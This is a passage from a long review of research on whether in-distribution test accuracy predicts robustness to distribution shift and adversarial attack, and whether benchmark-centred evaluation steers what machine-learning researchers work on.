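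Some models have since become more robust without a matching gain in ID accuracy. The camera-trap models compared earlier made fewer errors at new sites in 2026 than in 2018, with almost no improvement at familiar ones. This is roughly a gain in effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on camera-trap images, possibly because ImageNet contains a wider range of viewpoints. They did not conclude that researchers should work only on ID accuracy, partly because some shifts showed no linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy.

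### Shifts without a line

The clearest such shift was in Camelyon17, a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. A model must classify each image by whether it contains tumor. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and stains its slides differently. Among Miller and colleagues' models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%.

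To find out how common this was, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, formed 172 pairs of ID and OOD data from 36 datasets and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on them. Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on a large dataset, here ImageNet, and training it further on a smaller one. Some pairs showed the familiar line, with OOD accuracy rising as ID accuracy rose. In others, models with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues had described. In a third group, every model failed on the OOD data, whatever its ID accuracy. The remaining pairs showed no clear trend.

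Wenzel and colleagues never found that better in-distribution (ID) accuracy systematically went with worse out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They also found that ID error predicted OOD error better than any other single measure they could compute from ID data. They therefore advised people who want robust models to focus on reducing ID error. This advice would be reasonable if better ID accuracy never systematically went with worse OOD accuracy, since improving ID accuracy would then sometimes help and at worst do nothing.

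### How selection by ID score hides a trade-off

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that out-of-distribution accuracy sometimes fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, and they suggested why others had missed this. They started with ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each, a linear classifier, and retrained that layer with ten more seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

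In nearly all of the ten networks, further retraining raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the team looked for a wider range of models. They trained 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalized any two that responded to the same features in the same way, which forced some copies to use features that ordinary training would have passed over. The pattern was much easier to see among these 24,000 models. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the models that did best there did not have the highest ID scores.

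Teney and colleagues then dropped most of their data, keeping only the ordinary models that had trained for ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together. The falling lines disappeared, leaving the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for models with equal ID accuracy. Differences between the ten networks had hidden the trend within each one.

Choosing models by their ID score has the same effect. Researchers commonly train a model for many passes, keep the version with the best ID accuracy and discard the others, which may include those that would have done best on shifted data. Teney and colleagues cite one benchmark whose creators tuned every method this way, ended up with ID accuracies of 98% to 99%, and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy. They were unlikely to find one in such a narrow range of ID scores. Judging models by ID error can therefore hide evidence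 against that convention.

Teney and colleagues also tested five datasets they had picked without knowing what pattern to expect. In four, they report inverse relations "to different extent" between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. The trade-off was clear in two. One sorts research abstracts from different years by subject. The other, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most of the training birds appear on the matching background, but the test data lack this link, so a trade-off is unsurprising. For toxic comments, the trade-off depended on how the team trained the model. For yearbook portraits, the overall relation was positive, with a slight trade-off among the most accurate models. On the fifth dataset, hospital records, both kinds of performance mostly rose together. They say it is hard to estimate how often inverse relations occur.

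### A linear example

Teney and colleagues show that a trade-off can arise even in linear regression, using two kinds of features. An invariant feature has the same relation to the answer in every setting. A spurious feature is the answer plus some noise, and the amount of noise depends on the setting. They prove that adding a spurious feature always reduces the ID error, and that it increases the OOD error if the noise changes enough.

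A small case with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Let the answer be *y* = *x* + *e*, where *x* is a visible, invariant feature and *e* is an unseen part with variance 1. A spurious clue *s* equals *y* plus noise with standard deviation α. A model that predicts *y* from *x* alone has a mean squared error of 1 in every setting. A model that also uses the clue predicts *x* + *k*(*s* − *x*), where *k* is the weight it gives to the clue, and its mean squared error is

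(1 − *k*)² + *k*²α²

Suppose α is 0.5 in the training data. The best weight is then *k* = 0.8, which reduces the ID error from 1 to 0.2. If the clue is much noisier in a new setting, with α = 3, the same model has an error of 5.8, nearly six times that of a model that ignores the clue.

Varying the weight *k* produces the rise and fall seen in Camelyon17. As *k* goes from 0 to 0.1, the ID and OOD errors both fall, the OOD error from 1 to 0.9. From 0.1 to 0.8, the ID error keeps falling while the OOD error rises. A researcher who looked only at models with small weights would report that both errors fall together.

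Whether using the clue helps also depends on the size of the shift. With *k* = 0.8, it still helps in the new setting as long as α is below about 1.22, more than twice its value in training. Even heavy reliance on a spurious clue can therefore help a model when the shift is mild, which may be one reason that results on rebuilt test sets fall so close to a line.

### Wrong labels in the training data

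Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested this on handwritten digits whose color was linked to the label more strongly in the training data than in the OOD data. They deliberately mislabeled some of the training examples and trained networks until the networks fitted every example, including the mislabeled ones. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but with more wrong labels, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy.

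The researchers propose memorization as the mechanism. A network cannot fit a wrong label using features that matter to the task, so it has to use irrelevant details of the image. These details may do little harm on in-distribution data, but a shift can change them and disturb the network's predictions. The researchers also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with an artificial link between region and label. Among networks that fully fitted noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. The relation was positive with clean labels. It was also positive, though weaker, when training stopped before the network had memorized the noisy labels.

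More data of the same kind may not improve robustness. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, enlarging the training set raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorize. The satellite experiment corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, far more than expected in a carefully labeled dataset, so it shows that higher in-distribution accuracy can come with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, but not that this is common.

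### Whether shift benchmarks test for shortcuts

Rising accuracy on a distribution-shift benchmark is reassuring only if the benchmark contains the kind of shift that matters. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, which may learn to call any animal on green grass a cow. If the out-of-distribution photographs come from another country but still show cows on grass and camels on sand, this shortcut also works on them. A model that relies on it more heavily may then score higher on both the original test set and the out-of-distribution set.

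Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model depends on spurious features, and show that under those conditions accuracy on the shifted data no longer rises with accuracy on the original test data. In most of the leading benchmarks they examined, the two still rose together. They conclude that these benchmarks are misspecified for testing this kind of robustness, and recommend looking for data from events that changed the usual correlations, such as a pandemic.

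The argument undermines the inference that shortcuts seldom hurt, which rests on benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy. It does not show that shortcuts often hurt. If researchers kept only the datasets without this rising trend, they would find that in-distribution accuracy never predicts robustness, but only because of how they chose the data. Someone whose deployed model faces shifts like those in the older benchmarks can still benefit from the trend.

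A strong overall correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can also hide failures within a single benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. One case uses camera-trap data from Beery and colleagues, with three sites for training and a fourth for OOD testing. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 across all images from the fourth site, but −0.77 on a group of about 1,000 of them (16%). These images tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others looked more like the training images.

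With chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from the training data, the overall correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86, but it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. The overall trend can contradict the trend on most of the data because a large gain on the remaining images can outweigh a small loss on the majority. For example, a model with higher ID accuracy than another could do 2 points worse on this 77% and 20 points better on the rest, which would make its overall accuracy on these X-rays about 3 points higher.

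The search was designed to find negative correlations, so finding some is weak evidence by itself. To guard against flukes, the team chose images with one group of models and measured the correlation on other models. They also found that randomly chosen subsets kept the positive relation. But they selected and tested on the same images, so new X-rays from the same hospital might not divide as neatly. The subsets also varied widely in size. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest with a clear negative correlation held only 6% of the data. Salaudeen and colleagues later softened their main conclusion. In the preprint they say that the rising line is "often" an artifact of pooling different images, and in the published abstract they say that it "can be" one.

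### Deliberate attacks

Miller and colleagues note that ordinary training usually gives a model little or no resistance to adversarial examples, however accurate the model is, while special methods can give it a good deal. The most common of these methods is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. Two models with similar ID accuracy can therefore differ greatly in accuracy under attack, depending on how they were trained.

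Wenzel and colleagues found that adversarial error varied closely with ordinary ID error across their networks, which seems to conflict with this. But they fine-tuned all of them in ordinary ways, so their result suggests only that the more accurate of such models withstand the chosen attacks somewhat better. It does not show that accuracy can replace adversarial training.

A hypothetical example shows how accuracy and resistance to attack could compete. Suppose an image has one strong feature, which by itself identifies the right class 89.4% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature averages +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1, so it is nearly useless alone. The most accurate linear model combines all the features and is right 99.1% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 can reverse the average of every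 weak one, which cuts the model's accuracy to about 14%. A model that used only the strong feature would drop from 89.4% to 88.5%. Selecting by test accuracy favors the combined model, even though it does much worse than guessing under attack.

Measurements on trained networks are consistent with such a tradeoff. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on sets of neighboring video frames that look alike to people, scoring each model on the frame it handled worst. On one of the two video datasets, these models were 6.7 points more accurate, on average, than expected from their accuracy on single frames. Yet adversarially trained versions of one standard network were 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the same network with ordinary training, because they had lost more general accuracy than they gained in stability. On the paintings and sculptures, one adversarially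 trained model was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, so the loss in general accuracy does not always outweigh the gain in robustness.

In Bunzel's 2026 comparison of CIFAR-10 models, the most robust model still made nearly thirteen times as many errors on unaltered images as the best ordinary model. This gap does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because the two models differ in other ways and better methods might reduce it. People can read both attacked and ordinary digits, so accuracy and robustness are compatible at least for those images. For now, though, a developer who picks the CIFAR-10 model with the best held-out score gives up most of the available protection against attack.

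### Which failures decrease as accuracy rises

The second premise, that lower ID error does not remove robustness failures, holds for every kind of shift in these experiments, because even the best models lost accuracy on the mildest shift. The stronger claim that lower ID error does not even reduce these failures is wrong for many natural shifts. When researchers improve ID accuracy, accuracy also improves on rebuilt test sets, on later satellite images and often at new camera sites. In those cases, neglecting robustness loses only the gains that other work would have added.

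In these studies, broader training data was the most promising way to make models more robust than their test accuracy would predict. A typical leaderboard fixes the training set, so it encourages higher test accuracy and the robustness expected to come with it, but rules out one of the few known ways to gain more.

The premise is much stronger for shifts that break a shortcut, because ID accuracy may then be uninformative or even misleading, as it was on some of the tissue and X-ray images. A developer cannot tell from the ID score whether this is the case without at least some labeled data from the new setting. For deliberate attacks, the premise holds with few reservations, since ordinary training leaves models vulnerable and the methods that protect them have usually lowered the ID score.

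None of these studies measured corner cases directly. The worst-region score for satellite images and the worst-frame score for video come closest, but neither concerns rare events with serious consequences. A falling average error does not show whether failures that affect one image in 100,000 are becoming more or less common, because even eliminating them would lower the average by only 0.001 percentage points. Better models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but a plot of ID accuracy against OOD accuracy could not show it.

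## How much published evaluation rests on held-out test data

The steering claim's third premise is that held-out error on in-distribution (ID) data dominates published evaluation. One team checked this directly for vision and language research by recording what data each paper's models were tested on. Others counted closely related things, such as the merits that authors claim for their work or the number of datasets that a community shares. Most of the papers in these studies appeared before general-purpose language models became common, so the counts mainly describe the years in which the steering claim took shape.

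### Test data in 195 papers

Hutchinson and colleagues came closest to measuring how much published evaluation rests on held-out test data. They sampled 100 language papers from ACL (20 per year from 2017 to 2021), 75 computer vision papers from CVPR (2019 to 2021) and 25 papers from the 2021 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. For each paper, they recorded the metrics, whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and whether the paper reported statistical significance, error bars or an analysis of errors. Five of the 200 papers evaluated no model, which left 195.

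Of these, 175 (90%) reported results on ID data and 53 (27%) reported results on other data. Some papers did both. If every paper used at least one kind of data, the totals imply this breakdown:

| Test data | Language (97 papers) | Vision (98 papers) | All (195 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID only | 69 (71%) | 73 (74%) | 142 (73%) |
| ID and other | 9 (9%) | 24 (24%) | 33 (17%) |
| Other only | 19 (20%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (10%) |

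The premise is largely right for these conferences, where nearly three quarters of the papers gave no result on data from another source. Vision researchers who used such data almost always reported an in-distribution result as well, while language researchers more often reported only one of the two.

Even the 27% probably overstates how many papers tested a model under distribution shift. Some of the "other" data did involve a shift, as when researchers trained a program on texts about earthquakes and tested it on texts about floods. But the team also included hand-made word lists and reference translations (human translations used to score a translation program) in this category, and neither involves such a shift. Their list of data types has no entry for deliberately altered inputs, so they could have put papers on adversarial attacks in either group.

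Sampling error is a minor concern, at about 6 points either way for the 73%. The coding deserves more caution because the team divided the papers by expertise and settled the categories by discussion, but gave no figure in their account of the method for how often two readers of the same paper agreed. Four of the five had also co-written *Thinking Beyond Distributions*, the paper that made the steering claim, so they were not neutral readers. Still, whether a test set is a random slice of the same dataset is usually a matter of fact.

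The other columns of their table are relevant to corner cases. Only 31 papers (16%) reported a significance test, and only 26 (13%) reported any kind of error bar. None of the 73 CVPR papers with evaluations tested for significance. The team also noticed that authors seldom analyzed a model's mistakes, showed examples of its behavior, or scored subgroups of the data separately. Researchers could have done all of this with the ID test data they already had. The most common metrics don't help with corner cases either. Accuracy appeared in 76 papers, and the F-score and similar measures of overlap, which weight false alarms and misses equally, appeared in 74.

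### What highly cited papers mean by "generalization"

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined what researchers present as the merits of their work. They took 100 of the most cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and labeled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each promoted, such as accuracy, simplicity or privacy. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and generalization in 89%.

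The second figure, 89%, covers three labels that Birhane and colleagues merged under generalization: generalization itself, avoiding a discrepancy between training and test data, and flexibility, meaning that a method extends to other tasks. Their examples include a theoretical bound on error, a claim to beat rival methods on several datasets, and a remark that a paper deals with error on the training data and leaves test error aside. The figure is therefore not evidence of a field preoccupied with robustness, though it might suggest one to the many readers who take generalization to mean coping with unfamiliar conditions. According to Birhane and colleagues, authors understood generalization in terms of performance, so a model "generalized" when it scored well on a range of samples, datasets or tasks. Authors rarely justified their choice of datasets or discussed whether the results would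 hold beyond them.

The team also found that authors consistently treated performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions, all weighted equally. Rostamzadeh and colleagues objected to this same metric. None of the 100 papers discussed an alternative weighting, and 98 mentioned no possible negative consequence of the work, so few could have discussed rare errors with severe effects.

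Robustness had its own label but was not among the six most common values, the sixth of which, novelty, appeared in 77% of papers. Of 100 labeled sentences that the team drew at random for an appendix, at least nine carry the robustness label, and six of those concern adversarial attacks or defenses against them. Some of the most cited work of 2018 and 2019 was therefore about attacks. But many such sentences could come from a few papers, so they aren't enough to establish what share of papers dealt with robustness. The label was also broad enough to cover a sentence saying only that a result held across different network designs.

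The reliability of the exact percentages depends on how consistently the team applied its labels. Pairs of readers independently labeled 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences. But most sentences lack most values, so two readers would often agree by chance. A version of Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45 for the values in each paper, where 1 is perfect agreement. The readers agreed more on which values were the most common, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. The team chose famous papers because they both reflect and shape what the field admires, so the results are a poor guide to the average paper.

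The team also trained a simple word-based program on its labels and ran it on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987. Mentions of performance, accuracy and the state of the art seem to have become gradually more common. The team advises caution about this trend, partly because the program was applied to papers from years outside its training data, which is a form of distribution shift.

### Generalization tests in language research

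Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, used "generalisation" in a stricter sense, for tests in which the training and test data differ systematically. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, for papers with a form of "generalize" in the title or abstract, and classified 619 experiments from 449 of them.

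More than 30% of the studies tested a model on a different domain, such as another genre of text. Robustness was the next most common focus, in the narrower sense of solving a task without relying on misleading patterns in the training data. Almost half of the studies used existing differences between collections of text, while 11% used entirely artificial data. Only 3% were motivated by fairness. Interest was growing, since the search found very few papers from before 2018 and more than 1,200 papers mentioned the subject in a title or abstract over five years.

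Hupkes and colleagues nevertheless state that systematic testing of this kind is not the norm. Their sample cannot establish that, because it contains only papers that profess an interest in generalization and so doesn't show how many other papers lacked such tests. Their keyword search also missed papers that used the word "transfer" instead, and they excluded studies that combine text with images or other media. Hutchinson's language sample gives a partial indication of how common such tests are. Of its 97 ACL papers, 28 used test data that were not in-distribution, and some of those 28 used reference translations or word lists.

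A growing share of the experiments had what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift, meaning that the researchers claimed to test generalization but did not examine how the test data related to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the use of enormous training collections, many of them private. If a model has learned from a large part of the web and outsiders cannot inspect the collection, they cannot tell whether a given test question is new to the model. Hutchinson's team could sort the test data in 195 papers into in-distribution and other data because most authors had split a known dataset themselves, but that sorting may be impossible for a general-purpose language model.

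### Dependence on a few shared datasets

Researchers' dependence on benchmarks also varies with whether they spread their tests over many datasets or concentrate them on a few. Koch, Denton and colleagues measured this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) using Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers cataloged papers, datasets and tasks. They studied 133 task communities, such as the people working on face recognition or sentiment analysis, and 26,691 papers that used 2,063 datasets.

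Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community uses *n* datasets, and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the number of times its papers use dataset *i*, then

*G* = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

where *x̄* is the average number of uses per dataset. The team multiplied this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct a bias in small samples. After the correction, the coefficient is the average difference between two datasets' use, divided by twice the average use. It equals 0 if all the datasets are equally popular and 1 if a single dataset gets all the use.

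In 2020 the median community had a coefficient of 0.60. A hypothetical community with five datasets would have the same coefficient if the datasets accounted for 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 percent of uses. The average difference between two of these percentages is 24, and dividing that by twice their average of 20 gives 0.60.

To see whether concentration was rising, the team fitted a statistical model that allowed for each community's size, age and typical level of concentration, and found an increase of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. This increase was moderate, similar to the 0.10 rise in the coefficient when the made-up community changes from 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 uses to 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5. Computer vision followed the general pattern. In language research, concentration grew more slowly than elsewhere in every version of the model, and whether it grew at all depended on the version.

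In the median community, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that community's own task, but at least 57.8% of dataset use went to datasets borrowed from other tasks. Koch and colleagues call it striking that communities kept creating datasets but used them less than borrowed ones. Language researchers were again the exception, with borrowed datasets making up a median of 27.4% of their dataset use. Someone who builds a test for a neglected kind of failure therefore cannot count on others adopting it.

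Some concentration is useful, as the team acknowledges, because researchers can compare methods only if they share a test, and large datasets are expensive to make. A more basic limitation for the steering claim is that the measure ignores what the datasets contain. If everyone in a community switched from one ID benchmark to one benchmark of shifted data, the coefficient would stay the same. The catalog is also incomplete, particularly for older papers, though the missing papers tend to have had little impact.

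Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), counted datasets per paper instead. They drew 140 papers at random from four conferences between 2016 and 2021 and excluded 37 that did not involve benchmarks. The remaining 103 used 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics on average. More than 65% used three datasets or fewer, so a minority with many datasets must have raised the average. This count doesn't separate ID from shifted data either, so a paper that uses four datasets may report only ID results.

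The main part of that paper reviews 107 earlier analyses of how evaluation goes wrong. Some problems arise within a single benchmark. About 10% of the test images in the image dataset CIFAR-100 have duplicates in the training set, and removing them lowered models' performance by up to 14% in relative terms. Other problems arise when people expect a benchmark result to hold elsewhere. Models for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert as treatment, so they failed more often on untreated patients. Liao and colleagues found similar failures in fields from translation to recommendation systems. But they collected papers that analyze evaluation, many of them written to criticize it, so the count doesn't show how often evaluations fail.

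More recent counts of datasets give similar results. In *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalog of research findings about AI models, most findings from the 2025 ICLR conference rest on one dataset and one model. These figures are for single findings rather than whole papers, so they can't be compared directly with the average of 4.1.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, after refining its instructions on 400 papers that people had already coded. Among papers with experiments, the share that used at least one open dataset rose from 68% to 91%, which makes it easier to compare methods on common tests. However, separately collected test sets such as ObjectNet and the rebuilt ImageNet sets are also public, so this share doesn't show how many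 papers relied on held-out data. The team recorded whether authors explain how they split their data, but not whether the test portion came from a different source.

### From reporting habits to research attention

A paper can report ID error and still be about robustness. If 100 papers all give a model's accuracy on ordinary test images, the share reporting ID accuracy is 100% whether 10 or 20 of them also study attacks. The 90% in Hutchinson's sample is compatible with a great deal of robustness research or almost none. Birhane's labels have the same overlap, since one of the random examples of a performance claim concerns "high robust accuracy", meaning accuracy under attack. The 27% that used other data is more informative, but researchers sometimes add such a test to a paper on an unrelated subject.

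Shares and totals can also move in opposite directions. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a topic that lost half its share over that decade would still have had about five times as many papers at the end. Research attention to that topic, defined as a share, would have fallen, although someone waiting for a solution might care more about the increase in papers.

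A widespread practice also doesn't have to influence what people choose to work on. Coakley and colleagues show how misleading it can be to infer a cause from two things that occur together. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019 to make authors document their experiments better, three other conferences followed, and ICLR introduced an optional statement. Documentation was much better by 2024, but the improvement had begun years before these changes. The team compared the rate of improvement before and after the change for seven kinds of documentation at each of the five conferences. Improvement was faster afterward in only 15 of 35 cases, no more than chance would produce. The clearest exception was the description of hardware, which improved faster after the change at every conference. Without the earlier years for comparison, nobody could have distinguished this one apparent effect of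 the checklists from the trends already under way.

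## How benchmarks might direct researchers, and the evidence that they do

The steering claim's fourth premise is that researchers work on what benchmarks reward. Benchmarks might influence which methods researchers use, such as neural networks instead of decision trees. They might also influence which problems researchers work on, such as accuracy on clear photographs instead of accuracy in fog. Most of the evidence concerns methods, but the steering claim depends on influence over problems, because a field could use one method for everything and still devote half its papers to robustness.

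### Reviewers, shared code and funders

Reviewers can reject a paper that leaves out a dataset they expect. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write that every machine learning researcher eventually faces a reviewer who complains that the paper didn't test on a certain dataset, or that its method fell short of the best score on it. Over time, they write, researchers learn to pick safe benchmarks. The team checked every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to pretrained language models, and all of them reported results on GLUE, a set of language tasks. That shows how firm the expectation was among highly cited papers, although some researchers may have used GLUE because their readers knew it.

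A dataset can become standard almost by accident. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how a team picks a dataset, perhaps for convenience, and its model does well. Later teams then have to use the same dataset to show that their models are better. When someone builds a more demanding dataset, researchers often report results on both instead of switching. A new robustness test can therefore add to the work that a paper requires.

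Shared code makes some experiments much easier than others. Dehghani and colleagues note that researchers commonly copy the code and settings of earlier successful models, or even start from the trained models. A small change to a leading method may then take little time to test on the usual benchmark, whereas someone studying rare road situations may have to collect the data first. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that established methods benefit from years of tuning, and that researchers must repeat much of this work for a new approach before anyone can compare the two fairly.

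Researchers also enjoy quick results. In *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025), the linguist Mark Liberman recalls that speech researchers at first objected to having their funders grade them, but were soon grading themselves as often as they could. He calls the cycle of training and testing "addictive". Searching for unknown failures doesn't give such steady feedback, because weeks of looking may turn up nothing.

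A problem without an accepted measure may be hard to publish on, because the researcher has to persuade reviewers that the problem matters, that the proposed measure is sound, and that the method works. This could hinder work on corner cases in particular, since someone who finds one dangerous scene for a driving system has no score to compare with anyone else's. This influence is also the hardest to check, because published papers don't include the projects that reviewers rejected or researchers gave up. Lotfi and colleagues recount, however, that a conference accepted the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, even though the paper made no claim to beat existing methods and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. It became one of the most cited papers in the field.

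Funders and investors can read a score without understanding the paper behind it. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that technology executives now quote to shareholders their companies' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A funder who picks the test also picks the problem it covers, and so can directly influence what researchers work on.

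These pressures could apply to tests on shifted data as well as tests on held-out data from the training distribution. Reviewers could demand results on shifted data, and researchers could share code for producing them. If benchmarks do affect what people work on, the effect on robustness depends on which benchmarks a community has adopted.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues argue that researchers will regard a method as superior only if it suits the benchmarks their community happens to use, and that this fit is partly luck. They call this the benchmark lottery. An early win attracts more researchers, who tune the method and raise its scores further. Nobody learns how well a rival method would have scored with the same effort.

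To find out how much rankings depend on the choice of tasks, they took the scores of 55 language models on SuperGLUE, an eight-task successor to GLUE, and ranked the models again on each of the 70 possible subsets of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one subset, and the subsets produced almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

They also ranked 32 image models on a suite of 19 tasks and compared the overall ranking with the ranking on each task. Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation:

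τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. The average correlation was about 0.60, so a single task's ranking matched the full suite's on about 80% of pairs on average. For some tasks the correlation was negative, so models that ranked higher overall tended to do worse on them. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the model with the best average did not come first on any of the tasks listed.

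Rankings may have been more stable on ImageNet and its replacements than in these results because those comparisons used only one kind of task, naming the main object in a picture. The 19-task suite is more varied, with tasks that range from naming flowers to estimating how far away a vehicle is. Many of the SuperGLUE models are also variations on one design, and if their scores are close, small differences could reorder them.

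The choice of tasks may also favor one model design over others. In seven of GLUE's nine tasks, a model must relate two pieces of text, for instance by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This suits Transformers, networks that can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different but equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other designs.

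Their experiments show that rankings change with the choice of tasks, but they do not measure whether researchers then turn to the top-ranked models. They also do not examine which problems researchers choose to study. A benchmark could rank the wrong language model first without changing how many people study robustness.

### From DARPA's contests to deep learning

Bernard Koch, who also led the study of dataset concentration, and David Peterson make the most detailed historical case for the premise in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). They draw on 45 interviews with researchers, executives and government program managers, and on archives going back to the 1950s. They also counted papers on five families of methods among 90,000 published at leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

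In their account, early artificial intelligence had plenty of ideas but no agreed way to choose between them. The defense agency DARPA gave large grants to a few favored groups and asked for little in return. Most funders avoided speech recognition because a prominent engineer had ridiculed it in 1969. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods.

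Charles Wayne organized the first contest in 1987. A statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. A year later, when five more teams took part, the statistical approach won decisively. According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The contests settled a dispute about methods that years of argument had failed to settle. They also brought researchers to a neglected problem, though the money would probably have attracted some of them without a shared test.

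Benchmarks spread to other areas in the 1990s, but methods remained varied for another two decades. Koch and Peterson say this was because limited data and computing power kept the rival families of methods about equally accurate, and because reviewers and theorists still valued other qualities, such as simplicity and efficient use of data. For example, papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows when a method learns well from few.

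This balance ended after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Publications on neural networks surged from 2013, while output on the other families stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced learning curves.

Koch and Peterson have since revised the paper as *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarking and deep learning. Researchers earned credit for accuracy on benchmarks, and large networks were unusually accurate. The networks were also so hard to explain that reviewers had less to judge besides the score, which made benchmarks even more important. The safest way to build a career was then to make small improvements to the leading method. Companies with a lot of data and processors had the same incentive. A scientist at Apple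 told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable".

Researchers disagreed openly about whether this was a loss. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy while accepting an award for a paper they had published ten years earlier. They recalled how strict reviewers had been about mathematical guarantees when the paper came out. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered that people who reject a better method because they lack a theory for it are like someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because that is where they can see. Critics of benchmarks could make the same complaint about researchers who study only problems they can score.

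The surge after 2012 is good evidence that a famous win can redirect a field. But the ImageNet contest had already been running for two years, so the change was in the result, not the benchmark. When a fair test shows that one method works much better, researchers have good reason to switch to it, and their switching does not show that the test distorted their judgment. The earlier decades also show that benchmarks alone do not narrow a field to one method. Koch and Peterson accept this and attribute much of the change to faster hardware, larger datasets and corporate money.

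A larger problem for the claim that benchmarks steer researchers is that the computational analysis counted papers by method, so a paper about attacks on neural networks counts as a paper on neural networks. The analysis is therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in the share of papers on robustness. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, the same year that deep learning took off, and concentration on a single method may have drawn more attention to its weaknesses.

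### Ideas that need time

In their position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Lotfi and colleagues worry about ideas that do badly on current benchmarks but would prove valuable later. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function coming to serve another, as when some jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. An idea can be put to a new use only if it survives until then. Fewer such ideas will survive if a field judges work mainly by benchmarks, and the researchers call this loss an "exaptation tax".

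One of its examples is machine translation. Researchers tried neural networks for it in 1997, but statistical methods led the benchmarks until about 2014. Another is the LSTM, a neural network for processing sequences, also introduced in 1997. It received little attention while the field preferred other methods, but it later powered voice assistants.

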